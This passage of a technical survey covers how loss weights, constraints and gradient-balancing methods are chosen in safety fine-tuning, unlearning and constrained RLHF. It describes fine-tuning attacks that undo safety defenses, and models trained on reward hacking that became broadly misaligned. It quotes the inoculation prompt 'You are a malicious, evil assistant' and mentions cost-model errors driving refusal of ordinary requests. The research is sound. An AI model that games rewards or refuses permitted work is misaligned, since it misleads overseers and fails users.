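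Separate test data and equal budgets do not help if the test is too easy. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied defenses meant to keep a downloadable model safe even after someone modifies it. Their score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning more harmful answers. Several of these defenses had failed at their default settings, so the team searched for better settings for two of them. The team tuned against a weakened version of the test because the designers of several defenses had assumed weaker threats.

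Tuning often helped on the weakened test. Tuning Booster, a defense that adds a weighted term to safety training, lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 at the default settings to 0.07, but lowered it only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuning a version of the defense TAR lowered the score on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. In five of six cases, the tuned defenses also damaged the model's general knowledge less than the default ones did.

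On the full-strength test, every score was 0.82 or higher, with or without tuning. A paper that reported only the weakened test could have presented Booster on Qwen3-8B as a near-complete solution. Fresh prompts and extra seeds would not have exposed the problem, because the score of 0.07 probably measured resistance to a weak threat accurately. Hossain and colleagues had even searched again for the most damaging version of the weakened test after choosing the defense's settings.

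This experiment shows that passing an easy test is weak evidence of passing a hard one, even for the same model and defense. Some setting of Booster might still pass the full-strength test, since the researchers never tuned the defenses against it.

A defense can also appear to succeed by making the model less capable. A publicly released model trained with TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But its accuracy on a difficult knowledge test was about 18% before anyone modified it, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from failing to follow the answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

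### Whether sweeps are simply good engineering

A developer could reply that choosing loss weights by trial is ordinary engineering, because the best value differs between models and a company should use whichever works best on its own product. The evidence supports much of this. Tuning reduced the damage that TamperBench's defenses did to general knowledge. Poorly tuned baselines misled metric learning researchers for years, so forbidding sweeps would make comparisons worse.

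*OpenUnlearning* makes a stronger version of the argument in the case of unlearning. A developer who has to remove specific content knows what it is, so they may test the model on that content and adjust the settings to make sure it is gone. The test set may then cover everything the developer needs to remove, whereas in ordinary machine learning it represents unknown future cases.

The argument works when the target is an exact string, such as a password or a credit card number, but not when it is a concept. Chew and colleagues give the example of photographs of Tokyo Tower, which vary in angle, background and style. They found that unlearned models often recognized the target better in new images than in the images used for unlearning, and performed worse on new examples of what they should have retained. Scores on the training images therefore overstated both forgetting and retention.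 Most safety properties are more like concepts than exact strings, because users can word a harmful request in endless ways.

The reply also mixes up a claim about one model with a claim about a method. If a company tries 20 loss weights and ships the safest model, it benefits from a lucky seed as much as from a good weight, though it still needs fresh prompts to measure how safe that model is. A research paper usually claims that a method will work for other people, who will train with new seeds and often on other models. Any improvement due to a lucky seed is an error in the evidence for that claim, and the compute used in the sweep counts toward the compute the method requires.

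### A protocol for trustworthy comparisons

None of the precautions below is new, and several of the works above already follow some of them.

1. Before the sweep, write down the rule for choosing a setting, such as the lowest harmfulness at a cost of no more than one point of task accuracy. Afterward, show how the result would change with a slightly different limit.

2. Choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another, keeping reworded versions of the same request together in one set. The final test should ideally come from a different benchmark and use a second judge. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) tunes on a cheap substitute for its final evaluation, partly because a single pass of the final one costs about $180 in fees for the judge model. Separation can therefore save money as well as reduce bias.

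3. Give every method, including plain fine-tuning and early stopping, the same number of runs and a search range suited to it. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range.

4. Retrain the best few settings with new seeds, leaving out the seed that won the sweep. Twenty settings with one seed each, followed by five new seeds for the best three, take 35 runs. Five seeds for all 20 settings would take 100. Report the average and the spread of the new runs.

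5. Plot safety against ability for every setting tried. *Forget What Comes Next* does this because picking a single configuration per method can change the ranking. The outer edge of such a plot is itself a selection of the luckiest runs, so the settings on it also need new seeds and fresh prompts.

6. Test the final model under the strongest conditions that the method is supposed to withstand, and let someone adapt the test to the defense. Results on weaker tests are still useful if the paper states what they cover.

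7. Report the number of trials, the metric that selected the winner, and whether the final evaluation reuses any data from the selection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* asks for all of these, and recommends that safety limits form part of the selection score, so that reward alone does not decide.

The final test also has to be large enough. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 7% one at two standard errors takes about 700 prompts per model if each model gets its own sample. Using the same prompts for both models lowers this number, but 100 prompts will rarely be enough.

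Researchers who cannot do all of this can still apply their chosen loss weights, unchanged, to a model they did not use for tuning, as Kaczér and colleagues did.

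## Can constraints or automatic balancing replace hand-tuned weights?

A loss weight does not fix the level of either term, so a developer who needs to keep harmful answers below some limit has to search for a weight that does so. Some researchers avoid this search by stating the limit as a constraint and letting an algorithm adjust the weight. Others set no limit and balance the terms automatically with a rule based on their gradients. Both approaches replace the hand-tuned weight with other settings, which are often easier to choose.

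### A problem that no fixed weight can solve

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that developers should use constraints for any requirement that is non-negotiable. They start with a problem in one variable:

$$\text{minimize } \cos x \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sin x \leq \epsilon, \qquad 0 \leq x \leq \pi/2$$

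Over this range $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises, so the best choice is the largest $x$ that the limit allows, $x^* = \arcsin \epsilon$. With a limit of 0.6, $x^*$ is about 0.64 and the main loss is 0.8.

A fixed weight $c$ means minimizing $\cos x + c \sin x$. The second derivative, $-\cos x - c \sin x$, is negative, so the curve bends downward and its lowest point is always at one end of the range. The total is 1 at $x = 0$ and $c$ at $x = \pi/2$. Any weight below 1 therefore gives $x = \pi/2$, where $\sin x = 1$ breaks the limit, while any weight above 1 gives $x = 0$, which is much stricter than the limit requires and has the worst possible main loss.

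The derivative of the total is zero at $x^*$ if the weight is $\tan x^* = \epsilon/\sqrt{1-\epsilon^2}$, which is 0.75 for a limit of 0.6. But the total there is $0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.6 = 1.25$, its maximum on the curve, so an algorithm that minimizes the total moves away from the right answer.

Real networks also have non-convex losses, and a sweep over weights can miss part of the trade-off curve in the same way. Developers can't easily check for this in advance, because finding the missing part means solving the constrained problem.

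Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits improve accountability. Lowering a loss weight looks like ordinary tuning, even when it lets a model give more unsafe answers, but other people can see and question a decision to raise a stated limit from 1% to 2%.

### How the multiplier finds the weight

Let $f$ be the main loss, $g$ the quantity to restrain and $\epsilon$ the constraint level. The simplest Lagrangian method repeats two updates:

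$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda\,(g(x) - \epsilon)\big)$$

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta_x\,\big(\nabla f(x) + \lambda \nabla g(x)\big)$$

The algorithm first raises the multiplier $\lambda$ in proportion to how far $g$ is above the limit. If $g$ is below the limit, it lowers $\lambda$, but never below zero. It then takes an ordinary gradient step with $\lambda$ as the loss weight. If the multiplier's step size $\eta_\lambda$ is zero, $\lambda$ never changes and the method is the same as using a fixed weight.

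In the earlier quadratic example, with a main loss of $(x-3)^2$ and a penalty of $x^2$, a weight of 1 was too small to meet the limit of 0.5. If we assume for simplicity that training reaches the minimum, $x = 3/(1+\lambda)$, between multiplier updates, a step size of 0.1 gives the following first updates and final result.

| Update | Multiplier | $x$ | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 3.00 | 9.00 |
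| 1 | 0.85 | 1.62 | 2.63 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 1.45 | 2.11 |
| Final | 3.24 | 0.71 | 0.50 |

If the main loss were $(x-1)^2$, the multiplier would settle at 0.41. The developer sets the same limit of 0.5 in both cases. Ziegler and colleagues' controller for the KL penalty worked on a similar principle, raising and lowering the weight to reach a target divergence.

The simple updates fail on the cosine problem. At the correct multiplier, $x^*$ is a peak of the total loss, so if $x$ is slightly too large, the gradient step makes it even larger. The multiplier then rises until it pulls $x$ back past the solution. Depending on the limit, $x$ keeps oscillating or gets stuck at one end of the range.

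Ramirez and colleagues fix this with damping, which adds a part to the multiplier that responds immediately to the current violation:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{accumulated}} + \kappa\,(g(x) - \epsilon)$$

This has the same effect on $x$ as adding $\frac{\kappa}{2}(\sin x - \epsilon)^2$ to the loss. At $x^*$ the second derivative becomes

$$-\frac{1}{\cos x^*} + \kappa \cos^2 x^*$$

which is positive if $\kappa > 1/\cos^3 x^*$. The peak has then become a valley that gradient descent can settle in. A limit of 0.6 needs $\kappa$ above 1.95, and a limit of 0.8 needs it above 4.6. Ramirez and colleagues used $\kappa = 12$ and recovered the correct answer for limits from 0.1 to 0.8. For a limit of 0.9 the threshold is 12.07, so the same damping would narrowly fail. Damping is therefore a new setting that depends on the problem, though in theory any value above the threshold works.

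### How much tuning a constraint saves

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task that required the model's average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers as fixed weights and as multiplier step sizes. The table shows the average probability for five of them.

| Number tried | As a fixed weight | As a multiplier step size |
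|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 59.6% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 70.0% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 70.0% |

None of the 20 weights came within a percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The other five step sizes were too small for the multiplier to reach the right value before training ended. The closest weight, 2.15, overshot the target and gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the constrained runs.

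Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid might well contain a suitable weight between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at about 1.83, which suggests searching near that value. Counting successes on a shared grid is also somewhat arbitrary, because a weight and a step size are different quantities. The range of usable step sizes is more informative. It ran from about 0.002 to 100, a factor of nearly 50,000. However, the task was very easy to optimize. It had 400 data points and a linear model, and every update used all the data, so sampling noise could not disturb the multiplier.

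In another experiment, finding a suitable loss weight took seven training runs. The goal was a small network for recognizing handwritten digits with at most half of its connections active, to within one percentage point. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% active and a weight of 1 left 25.3%. Repeatedly splitting the interval between them gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%, at a weight of 0.221. A constrained method can reach the target in one run.

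Adding the multiplier increased the median training time by 5.2% on the classification task and by 1.6% on a sparsity task, from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes. Seven fixed-weight runs of the sparsity task, at 8.17 minutes each, would take 57 minutes. However, the sparsity example does not show that a poor weight harms the model, because accuracy on the training data was at least 99.96% in all seven runs, including the one that removed three-quarters of the connections.

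### Where the case for constraints is weaker

Many auxiliary terms express a preference and have no natural limit. The KL penalty is often one of these, since few developers could say how many nats of divergence are acceptable, and an invented limit is as arbitrary as an invented weight. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty may suit such terms better than a constraint, and that fixed penalties are simple to use and often give adequate results after moderate tuning.

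Constrained training can also be unstable. The algorithm estimates the violation from a small batch of examples, so the multiplier follows a noisy signal. In a batch of 10 answers, the share of harmful ones can be 0% or 10% but never 5%, so a 5% limit appears either broken or comfortably met at almost every update. The usual remedies, such as damping and averaging over time, add their own settings. Ramirez and colleagues say that constrained methods often need tuning, whereas the optimizer Adam works without it in ordinary training. One advantage over a fixed weight is that a multiplier that never stops growing often indicates that the model cannot meet the limit.

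A model can also meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. Ramirez and colleagues point out that penalties have the same problem, but a developer may trust a stated limit more than a penalty, so checking the limit on fresh prompts is especially important. For safety, it may be sensible to train with a stricter limit than the finished model has to meet.

Sometimes no multiplier is necessary. Ramirez and colleagues recommend building a requirement into the model when possible, as a top-$k$ rule does for sparsity.

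### A constraint on harmfulness

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to chatbot training. It uses a reward model trained on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model trained on judgments of harmfulness. The goal is to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(y)] \leq d$$

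Training alternates between updating the language model to increase $r - \lambda c$ and updating $\lambda$. The algorithm estimates the cost with a moving average, which smooths out some of the noise between batches.

*Safe RLHF* also keeps a KL penalty, and handles it in a way that makes its strength independent of the multiplier. Let $k$ be the log-ratio that the penalty is based on. The algorithm subtracts half of the penalty, $\frac{\beta}{2}k$, from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined objective by $1 + \lambda$:

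$$\frac{\left(r - \frac{\beta}{2}k\right) - \lambda\left(c + \frac{\beta}{2}k\right)}{1+\lambda} = \frac{r - \lambda c}{1+\lambda} - \frac{\beta}{2}k$$

The size of the KL term no longer depends on $\lambda$, but the reward's weight shrinks as $\lambda$ grows. At $\lambda = 9$ the reward counts for a tenth as much, so the KL penalty is ten times stronger relative to it. *Safe RLHF* also adds a PTX loss with its own coefficient. The constraint therefore replaces one hand-chosen weight but leaves the KL and PTX coefficients to be set by hand.

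*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to multimodal models, gives the multiplier update as

$$\ln \lambda \leftarrow \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C$$

where $J_C$ is the estimated violation and $\alpha$ is the step size. The logarithm keeps the multiplier positive, but it also makes small multipliers slow to respond. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a violation of 1, a multiplier of 1 grows by about 10% in one update and a multiplier of 0.1 grows by only 1%. If a model has been safe for a long time and then suddenly becomes harmful, the correction may come late.

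A model can also meet a limit on average cost and still have rare, severe failures. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) surveys several later methods that address this. One requires the limit to hold with high statistical confidence, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs. Researchers do not all agree that the multiplier should adapt, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes enforcing the limit with a fixed penalty instead.

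### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, apply a constraint to supervised fine-tuning on data that contains harmful examples. For each example in a separate safety dataset, they measure $\Delta_i$, the increase in the model's loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began. They aim to satisfy a chance constraint under which $\Delta_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ for at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the safety examples.

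Counting violations gives no useful gradient, because the count jumps from 0 to 1. They therefore replace it with a ramp that is never smaller than the count:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\big(0,\ 1 + b\,(\Delta_i - \tau)\big) \leq \alpha$$

The main experiments use $\tau = 0.1$, $b = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. With these values the ramp simplifies to $\max(0, 10\Delta_i)$, so the constraint limits the average of $\max(0, \Delta_i)$ to 0.005 nats. This is still a limit on an average, but improvements on some examples can no longer make up for losses on others.

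Their algorithm has no multiplier that builds up over time. At each step it computes the smallest correction that keeps the constraint satisfied. If $L$ is the fine-tuning loss and $g$ is the left side of the constraint minus $\alpha$, the model moves in the direction

$$-\nabla L - \lambda \nabla g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\kappa g - \nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2}\right)$$

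They set $\kappa$ to 1 divided by the learning rate. If $g$ changes linearly, the correction is then just large enough for $g$ to be zero or less after the step. In practice, the guarantee is only approximate because the algorithm estimates both gradients from batches of 10 examples.

Entesari and Fazlyab gave three models safety training, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. For a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, the table shows the share of 700 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, followed by task accuracy. The results after fine-tuning are averages over three seeds.

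| Method | Film reviews | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.0% / 94.0% | 35.0% / 17.0% |
| No defense | 54.6% / 97.3% | 63.7% / 63.3% |
| AsFT (penalty) | 37.1% / 95.2% | 34.8% / 13.8% |
| SafeGrad (removes gradient conflicts) | 44.5% / 96.7% | 49.5% / 54.2% |
| Chance constraint | 34.0% / 95.7% | 36.0% / 26.7% |

The constraint kept harmfulness at its earlier level on both tasks. On film reviews, it reduced accuracy only slightly, and harmfulness stayed between 31% and 34% as the share of harmful training data rose from 5% to 50%. On mathematics, the model learned much less than it did with no defense. Its accuracy was 26.7%, slightly below the 28.0% it had before the safety training, and varied by 11 points between seeds.

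The settings were easy to choose on film reviews, where harmfulness ranged from 30.0% to 35.0% as $\tau$ varied from 0 to 0.2 and $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2. A sweep on mathematics would have been more informative, because safety and accuracy conflict more there. Entesari and Fazlyab tuned their settings on one of the reported tasks but ran the competing defenses with settings from their original papers. The narrow range of harmfulness suggests that the tuning gave their method only a small advantage on that task.

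The correction needs a separate gradient for the constraint, which raised the time per step from 137 to 282 milliseconds. A version with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier avoids this slowdown. It was about as safe on film reviews but less safe on mathematics, with 38.0% harmful answers compared with 30.3%.

### What happens when the cost model is wrong

An algorithm can enforce a limit only on the harm that its cost model detects. If the limit is 5% and the cost model misses half of all harmful answers, the measured rate can be 5% while the true rate is 10%. Training can make this worse if undetected kinds of harmful answers earn a high reward, because the constraint does not discourage them. The multiplier also falls once the measured rate is below the limit, so a cost model that misses some harm weakens the penalty on the harm it does detect.

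The opposite error makes the model too cautious. If the cost model wrongly flags 6% of harmless answers, a model that answers every request harmlessly still exceeds a 5% limit. The multiplier keeps rising until the model avoids whatever triggers the false alarms, perhaps by refusing ordinary requests.

Entesari and Fazlyab ran into a related problem with models trained with Antibody, a method applied before fine-tuning to make models safer and harder to corrupt. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model gave harmful answers to 20.4% of the test prompts before constrained fine-tuning on film reviews and 37.8% after. The rate rose from 22.4% to 44.4% for the larger Qwen model and from 42.6% to 63.5% for Llama. Their constraint measures safety by the loss on a fixed set of safe answers, which apparently doesn't capture everything the models learned from Antibody. They also kept their earlier settings,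 so a stricter threshold might have helped.

A constraint relative to a reference model can also preserve that model's faults. In the main experiments, safety training had raised Llama's harmfulness rate from 55.3% to 78.6%, and the constraint then held it at about 78%, as designed. *DataRx* likewise found that adding more safety data from BeaverTails, the collection used here, made models less safe. Before using a relative constraint, a developer needs to check that the reference model is safe enough in absolute terms.

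### Balancing gradients by their length

Automatic balancing needs no limit. Jin and colleagues proposed a simple form for unlearning, called NGDiff, which divides each gradient by its length. If $g_R$ and $g_F$ are the gradients of the model's loss on retained and targeted text, the update moves against

$$\frac{g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert} - \frac{g_F}{\lVert g_F \rVert}$$

This is equivalent to a retain weight of $\lVert g_F \rVert / \lVert g_R \rVert$ that changes at every step. Multiplying either loss by ten has no effect, which removes the scale problems that make fixed weights hard to transfer.

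The dot product of this update with the retain gradient is $\lVert g_R \rVert (1 - \cos\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. This is never negative, so a small enough step does not raise the loss on retained text. By the same calculation, such a step does not lower the loss on the text to forget.

Jin and colleagues compared NGDiff with fixed weights on facts about fictional authors. Each cell shows how much of the targeted text the model could still reproduce, then how well it answered questions about the retained text.

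| Model | Retain weight 1 | Retain weight 9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

A fixed weight of 9 worked acceptably for Falcon but removed almost nothing from Mistral, whereas NGDiff removed nearly all the targeted text from every model. However, the sweep was coarse, and the best fixed weight for Phi-1.5 and Llama2 probably lies between 1 and 9.

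NGDiff removes the loss weight but remains sensitive to the learning rate. On Phi-1.5, a rate of 0.00001 removed too little, and a rate of 0.0001 cut performance on retained text from 100% to about 50%. Jin and colleagues therefore set the rate automatically. Every ten steps, they measure the loss on retained text at three points along the update, fit a parabola and choose the rate at its minimum. This raised performance on retained text from 0.61 to 0.75. An older method, GradNorm, learns the weights by gradient descent, but Jin and colleagues note that it adds three settings, two of them learning rates.

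Dividing by the gradient's length also amplifies batch noise as the retained loss approaches its minimum. The true gradient shrinks there, so noise makes up more of the measured gradient, which normalization still scales to unit length.

### Removing the parts that conflict

PCGrad, a method from multi-task learning, uses the gradient projection described earlier, but only when two gradients conflict, meaning their dot product is negative. In unlearning, let $g_f$ be the gradient of a forget loss that training minimizes and $g_r$ the retain gradient. If they conflict, PCGrad removes the part of $g_f$ that opposes $g_r$ before adding the two.

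*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* applies this separately to each module of a language model and introduces a stricter rule called SAGO. For each parameter, SAGO uses only the forget gradient if the two gradients have the same sign, and only the retain gradient if their signs are opposite.

Suppose the gradients for two parameters are $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (-6, 4)$.

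| Rule | Combined gradient | Product with $g_r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $(-4, 5)$ | $-3$ |
| PCGrad | $(-0.8, 6.6)$ | 5 |
| SAGO | $(2, 4)$ | 8 |

A gradient descent step on the plain sum of the losses would damage retention. PCGrad prevents this overall but still moves the first parameter in the direction that hurts retention, while SAGO never does.

The paper tested these rules on Zephyr-7B with the biosecurity questions from WMDP. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4% on these questions and 59.8% on general knowledge (MMLU). The table gives both scores after unlearning with plain gradient ascent and with SimNPO, a forget loss designed to weaken as forgetting proceeds.

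| Rule | Gradient ascent | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 24.7% / 25.1% | 26.1% / 26.7% |
| PCGrad | 24.5% / 53.0% | 28.7% / 56.4% |
| SAGO | 26.0% / 54.1% | 28.2% / 57.4% |

PCGrad accounts for nearly all the improvement, and SAGO adds about one point on general knowledge. SAGO helped more when the task was to forget 50 famous people and keep knowledge about related people.

The paper concludes that changing how gradients combine matters more than rebalancing losses, but its experiments don't show this. Both rules still weight the gradients, and the researchers varied these weights between 0.1 and 1 when they needed to match methods on forgetting, so the retain weight was never more than ten times the forget weight. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had to raise the retain weight to at least 40 before gradient difference (the plain sum with gradient ascent) became competitive. The plain sum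 may have failed in this paper because its retain weight was far too small. Hand-tuned RMU also did about as well on the same model in Huu-Tien and colleagues' experiments.

Removing gradient conflicts also gives developers little control over the result. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that with two losses, PCGrad converges to some point on the trade-off curve, but developers cannot choose which one. This may explain SafeGrad's results in the fine-tuning comparison above. SafeGrad applies the same idea to a task gradient and a KL-based safety gradient. It kept much more mathematical skill than the chance constraint but allowed many more harmful answers, so a developer with a strict safety limit could not use the resulting model.

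The learning rate can also remain a problem. *UNO* (2025) reports that one form of gradient surgery for unlearning still needed a carefully tuned learning rate to avoid destroying the model, and that a version that explicitly trained on the retained data was more robust.

### Learning the weight during training

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* learns RMU's retain weight with REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that tries values and shifts toward those that give better results. In experiments on removing toxic language, the final weights were 43 for Llama, 78 for Mistral, 5.7 for Qwen and 0.41 for Olmo. This 190-fold range among models of similar size suggests a single default weight would be a poor choice.

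For hazardous knowledge, the method had the best combined score for forgetting and retention on three of the four models. On Llama, it scored 0.00, compared with 0.29 for the untouched model, probably because general knowledge had fallen to the level of guessing. Besides learning the weight, the method replaces RMU's squared distances with cosines, so the results do not show how much the learned weight contributed.

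The signal used to learn the weights is questionable because it favors weights that lower the total loss. In the quadratic example, the lowest value of $(x-1)^2 + wx^2$ is $w/(1+w)$, which is smallest when $w = 0$. An algorithm that minimizes the total over both $x$ and $w$ would therefore set $w$ to zero and remove the penalty. The Lagrangian method avoids this by raising the multiplier while the model exceeds a stated limit. The learned weights in the experiments did not fall to zero, perhaps because training lasted only two passes through the data.

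*Learning What to Forget* addresses this problem by learning a weight for each token in the text to forget, so that training can leave ordinary words alone. To prevent the weights from all becoming 0 or all becoming 1, it fixes the share of tokens to select. One penalty enforces this share, and another pushes each weight toward 0 or 1. The method therefore replaces one set of hand-chosen weights with two new loss weights and the fixed share.

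### Whether a plain sum does as well

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other specialized methods with simply adding the losses, each with a weight of 1 (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). They used three image datasets and a set of simulated robot tasks, and gave every method standard regularization, such as dropout, a penalty on large parameters and early stopping.

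No specialized method consistently beat the plain sum, even on street scenes, where one loss was about ten times smaller than another. The plain sum also trained much faster. On a dataset of faces with 40 attributes to predict, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours, while PCGrad took more than a week.

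Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. PCGrad, for example, can stop wherever two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, even if the sum of the losses could still fall. Without regularization, the plain sum overfitted sooner, but it matched the others with early stopping alone. They also cite concurrent work by Xin and colleagues, who matched specialized methods by tuning fixed weights.

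Later unlearning research has only partly accepted this conclusion. Jin and colleagues cite Xin and colleagues' result as a reason to build on weighted sums, but they let the weights change during training and report large gains over three fixed ones. Unlearning also differs from the tasks Kurin and colleagues studied, in which one network could learn nearly all the training data for every task at once. A forget loss based on gradient ascent opposes the retain loss by design and has no minimum, so regularization is unlikely to make an equal sum work. Kurin and colleagues acknowledge that the plain sum may do worse in some settings. For unlearning, the fairer baseline is a weighted sum with retain weights tested up to at least several hundred and as many training runs as the automatic methods get.

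## Are methods with one main objective more reliable?

Constraints and automatic balancing still combine several terms during training. Another approach is to train with a single loss that defines success and build every other requirement into the training data, the prompts or the shape of that loss. If this makes training more reliable, results should vary less when a developer changes the remaining settings, the seed or the model.

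A small change to the earlier quadratic example shows when this should happen. In $(x-1)^2 + wx^2$, the two terms conflict over $x$, so the minimum depends on $w$. In $(x-1)^2 + wy^2$, they depend on different parameters, and the minimum is at $x=1$, $y=0$ for every positive weight. Conflict between the terms makes a weight hard to choose, so a design with one objective should help only if it removes that conflict as well as the visible weight.

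### Removing hazardous text before training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a design of this kind in *Deep Ignorance*. They removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using the ordinary next-token loss. A blocklist flagged every document with at least two suspicious technical terms. A one-stage filter discarded all the flagged documents, while a two-stage filter passed them to a small classifier and discarded only those with a hazard score above 0.0105. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute in every version.

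They applied the filters separately to the main pretraining data and to the higher-quality data used in a final phase. They measured hazardous knowledge as accuracy on two versions of the WMDP biosecurity test, where guessing gives about 25%. The completion version scores each possible answer separately, so the model can't compare the options.

| Main filter | Final-phase filter | Hazardous, multiple choice | Hazardous, completion | General ability |
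|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| One-stage | One-stage | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| One-stage | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | One-stage | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The four filtered models have similar results, which supports the claim that this design needs little tuning. But O'Brien and colleagues deliberately made the filters strict. They also released a model with a classifier threshold of 0.5, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents, but it is not in this comparison. Including it would have shown much more about how much the threshold matters. They trained one model per filter combination, and their error bars come from repeating the attacks, so the variation between pretraining runs is unknown. Three of the four filtered models scored higher on general ability than the unfiltered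 one, which suggests that chance or the replacement documents can move these scores by a point or two.

### Filtering compared and combined with circuit breakers

O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breakers, the representation-steering method described earlier, to the unfiltered model. Without tampering, circuit breakers and filtering worked about equally well. Hazardous knowledge was lower with circuit breakers on the multiple-choice test and lower with filtering on the completion test.

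The difference appeared when the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazardous biology text, more than ten times what earlier defenses applied after pretraining had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged. This is probably because circuit breakers disrupt access to knowledge that is still in the parameters, while a filtered model never learned it.

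Filtering has the opposite weakness. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models used it about as well as the unfiltered one. Models with circuit breakers were much worse at using it. Combining the two defenses also improved resistance to prompts with worked examples and to attacks on internal representations, but no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. A developer who wants both kinds of protection therefore has to bring back a weighted loss.

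Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other projects that filtered out toxic or harmful text. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. They suggest that models learn precise facts from a few documents but can be toxic or comply with a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Mixing deliberately false biology documents into the final phase was less successful than filtering, and the filtered models' scores on the hazardous test often rose.

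An older method, conditional training, keeps the bad text and labels it. Developers put a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, train with the ordinary loss, and prompt the model with the "good" marker when people use it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues compared this method with four other training objectives, using automatic scores for faults such as toxicity. One of the four was filtering, two weighted the loss by the score, and the last, unlikelihood training, added a weighted term that makes bad text less probable. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between reducing faults and keeping general ability, and it cut unwanted content by up to a factor of ten. It has no loss weight, but developers still have to choose the score that separates good from bad.

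### Asking for the unwanted behavior during training

Inoculation prompting, one of the fine-tuning defenses described earlier, uses a similar idea but doesn't need a label for each example. Developers add an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior likely, so the ordinary loss pushes the model less toward that behavior in other contexts. Two groups published the method in October 2025.

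Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on unpopular tastes in art and music. All three datasets caused emergent misalignment. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated it in every case, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. The same approach worked on a smaller GPT model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

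In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested smaller open models in four settings, with at least five seeds for most results. In one setting, they trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model only on code that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model nevertheless wrote more correct solutions after training than before. Applying the method to clean data did not significantly harm performance on the main tasks, but it reduced general instruction-following in one setting.

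The wording of the instruction matters much as a loss weight does. Wichers and colleagues adapted Azarbal and colleagues' divisor task, which teaches a model to agree with wrong answers. Telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct prevented much of this, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction far less effective. Tan and colleagues likewise found that instructions mentioning malice worked better than those mentioning only evil.

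Wichers and colleagues do offer a way to choose an instruction that takes little compute. Before training, the developer measures how often each candidate produces the unwanted behavior and picks the one that produces it most often. This measure's correlation with later success ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, none of the instructions had an effect on the Qwen model before training, so the measure could not rank them, although some of them worked when used in training.

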